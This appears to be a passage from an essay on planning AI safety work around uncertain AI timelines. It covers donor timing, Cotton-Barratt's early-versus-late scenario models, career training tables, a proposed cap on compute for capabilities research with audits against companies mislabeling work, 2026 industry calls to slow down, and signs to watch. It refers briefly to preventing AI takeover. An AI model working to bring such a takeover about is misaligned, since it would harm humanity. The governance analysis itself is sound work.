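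Donors can use the hazard rate to decide whether to spend or save, because money saved for next year is useful only if it isn't too late by then. At a 9% hazard, savings have to earn about 10% a year to keep their expected value, compared with about 4% a year at a 4% hazard. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that donors should probably be spending more now. A donor might still save in the hope of learning which projects work.

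### Early and late scenarios

Planners also have to decide how much effort to devote to the possibility that AI comes soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early scenarios can deserve more effort than their probability suggests. Nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, even to within a factor of ten, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. An extra researcher therefore helps more if AI comes soon, because fewer others will have had time to work on the problem.

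The value of extra work on early scenarios, relative to late ones, is the product of three ratios:

probability of early ÷ probability of late
× relevance of today's work to early ÷ relevance to late
× total work on late ÷ total work on early

Relevance matters because people can guess what will be useful in five years better than what will be useful in fifty. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, counting the next 20 years as early and the 50 after that as late. The median early-to-late ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early scenarios was worth about three times as much as extra work on late ones, even though early scenarios seemed much less likely.

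That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that it does, enough that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger until the problem arrives. The arrival date then no longer matters, and a comparison of how much work each scenario has received so far replaces the last two ratios.

The median estimate was that late scenarios had received three times as much work as early ones. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in the second model, work on late scenarios is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early ones.

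Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded only weakly that early scenarios deserved more attention. The individual estimates varied so much that the first model's answer could range from 0.12 to 153.

The probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. In the worked example, human-level AI has a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, when Cotton-Barratt's early period ends, and a 55% chance of arriving later. That raises the first ratio from 0.22 to 0.8. If the other medians still held, the first model would give about 12 and the second 2.4, so both would now favour early scenarios. But the other medians are out of date too. Far more people now work on the assumption that AI will come soon, which lowers the value of adding one more person.

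There are also reasons to hold back from betting on early AI. In a short scenario, less can change before AI arrives. The blogger thezvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, and if the situation is that bad, extra work may achieve little unless it buys time. Early bets also use up money and careers that would be valuable later. Cotton-Barratt also warned that a large effort premised on early AI could look silly if the date passes, making it harder to get attention for later risks. But fear of looking silly also discourages people from working on early scenarios, and Cotton-Barratt suspected that this effect was stronger.

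### Advice on careers and research

Cotton-Barratt recommends separate efforts for early and late scenarios instead of a single strategy for both. Direct research is the better approach for early scenarios, even if it rests on assumptions about what kind of AI people will build. Bringing more people into the field can take decades to produce results, so it is better suited to late scenarios. An unusually good opportunity in either is better than a typical one in the other, so people can reasonably choose based on their own skills and opportunities.

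thezvi gives similar advice for 2027. A plan that needs more time than that is a bad plan, and so is one that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

The survival figures allow a rough comparison of how long to train. Suppose a person could start useful research after either two or six years of preparation. The table shows how long they can expect to work in each case before human-level AI arrives, counting only the years up to the end of 2041.

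| | After two years of preparation | After six years of preparation | Productivity gain needed to justify the longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows from 2030 | 7.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.6 times |
| No slowdown | 3.7 years | 1.2 years | 3.2 times |

A long degree can still be worth it for someone who could not otherwise do the work, or who can contribute while studying.

80,000 Hours has recently drawn attention to policy that can move quickly. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes the newly elected Congress's term as possibly the two most important years for AI. A strong AI law would probably need 67 Senate votes to survive a presidential veto, so Wiblin suggests starting with measures that both parties already support, such as protecting model weights from theft and tightening export controls, and with bills that Congress has to pass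 anyway. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recommends that people outside politics learn what the options are, because voters' demands will shape the rules.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow down later, when it matters most. Christiano's Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods for aligning AI fail completely.

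### A cap on capabilities research

Growth in compute can also slow because people decide to limit it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In November, the same group made a more immediate proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). From January 2027, each company would use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, meaning any work that makes models more capable. The rest would go to serving customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse.

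Companies would first have to show how they use their compute. They would log and classify every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

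Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. In their example of a company without a cap, 66% of compute contributes to capabilities, so a 15% cap is a 4.4-fold cut. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, its capabilities compute returns to the old level after

log 4.4 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.07 years

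From then on, the company is about a year behind where it would have been. The delay is slightly shorter for nearer milestones. If progress depends on the total research compute spent from now on, a milestone that would take one year at full speed comes 11 months late.

Models of this kind may understate the delay. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that some advances may require researchers to start over, which takes much longer with less compute.

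A cap would cause a longer delay if compute were already growing slowly. The same 4.4-fold cut would take 2.1 years to make up if total compute doubled each year, and 4.4 years if it grew 1.4-fold each year. The cap also covers AI agents that help with capabilities research, so companies could not get around it by replacing experiments with AI labour, though they could still hire more people.

For a project that must finish before human-level AI arrives, a one-year delay in that arrival has the same effect as starting a year earlier. Without a compute slowdown, the delay raises the training programme's chance of finishing in time from 46% to 55% and the institution's from 10% to 19%. With a slowdown, each chance rises by only about three percentage points.

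### Objections to the cap

Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August forerunner of the proposal, argues that a constant share also has a drawback in that it gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research. The project would prefer to limit the risk each company may take per month, but thinks such a limit would be harder to run well and easier for a hostile government to abuse.

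Companies might also cheat or make mistakes, for example by generating training data before the cap starts or labeling capabilities work as safety work. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, and the delay would shrink from about 13 months to 10.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether compute for safety has to come from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, taking it from customers early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. Larsen and Dean's example does nearly the reverse, raising customers' share of compute from 19% to 51%. Gan's result depends on how much safety research a given amount of compute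 produces, which nobody has measured well.

The most common political objection is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. Chinese developers would have less to copy if American progress slowed, so ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It cites an estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage at nine to one. By these ratios, American developers would still have two to four times as much compute for capabilities research after a 4.4-fold cut, if Chinese developers devote a similar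 share of their compute to it.

Numbers may not be enough to settle the matter, though. Qian found in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

Another problem with a longer international slowdown is that chips keep accumulating while research is limited. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country breaking the agreement could use those chips for an intelligence explosion that might be over within days, before others could respond. The AI Futures Project considers this less of a concern for a short domestic cap.

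### Developers' calls for a slower pace

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

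Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Companies can't easily slow down together without government help, because an agreement between competitors to do so could break antitrust law, according to Holland & Knight.

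On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

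Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule. The delay is also small. Even if all AI progress had stopped for six weeks, the training programme's chance of finishing in time would be only about one percentage point higher.

Planners should therefore give chosen limits some weight but not rely on them. A 20% chance of a cap that delays AI by one year adds at most two percentage points to either programme's chance of success.

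### Signs to watch

The next table lists five indicators for checking which assumptions are holding. Their thresholds are rough and come from the projections for spending, chips and research speed.

| Sign | Assumption it tests | Reading that favours longer projects | Reading that favours shorter projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending guidance from the largest cloud companies | Growth in capital expenditure falls to about 12% in 2028 | Guidance for 2028 near 12% or lower | Guidance for 2028 near 50% or higher |
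| AI revenue | Developers can afford training systems that cost 2.35 times as much each year | Growth well below 2.35-fold for a full year | Growth above 2.35-fold through 2027 |
| Chip shipments | Growth in new computing power falls to about 1.6-fold in 2028 | Yearly growth near 1.6-fold | Yearly growth still near 2.5-fold |
| Compute shares | Developers keep most of their compute for capabilities research | Audited shares near 15% at every leading developer | Shares near two thirds, or no audited figures |
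| Research speed | AI makes up for no more than half of the growth lost in a slowdown | Progress returns towards its pace before October 2025 | Progress well above twice that pace |

Spending guidance gives the earliest warning, because companies commit money a year or more before new data centres open. Research speed is the most direct sign but the hardest to measure. OpenAI has begun to publish how well its models predict text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that this measure misses much of the progress, because it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while later stages of training greatly improved the models.

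The signs can also affect one another. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* argues that a deliberate slowdown would threaten one of the two main sources of demand for compute, although Invesco doubts that developers are serious about slowing down. If a cap freed chips from research, customers could use them, and shipments might stay high while research slowed. Shipments are therefore a poor guide to progress unless planners also know how compute is divided between research and customers.

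New evidence should change a plan only if it shifts the probabilities enough to make another plan better. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance of a slowdown, and so prefers the institution, which is the better choice if that chance is above about 40%. The cloud companies then announce 50% growth in spending for 2028, which the planner considers twice as likely without a slowdown as with one. This lowers the planner's estimate of the chance of a slowdown to 33%, so the training programme becomes the better choice.
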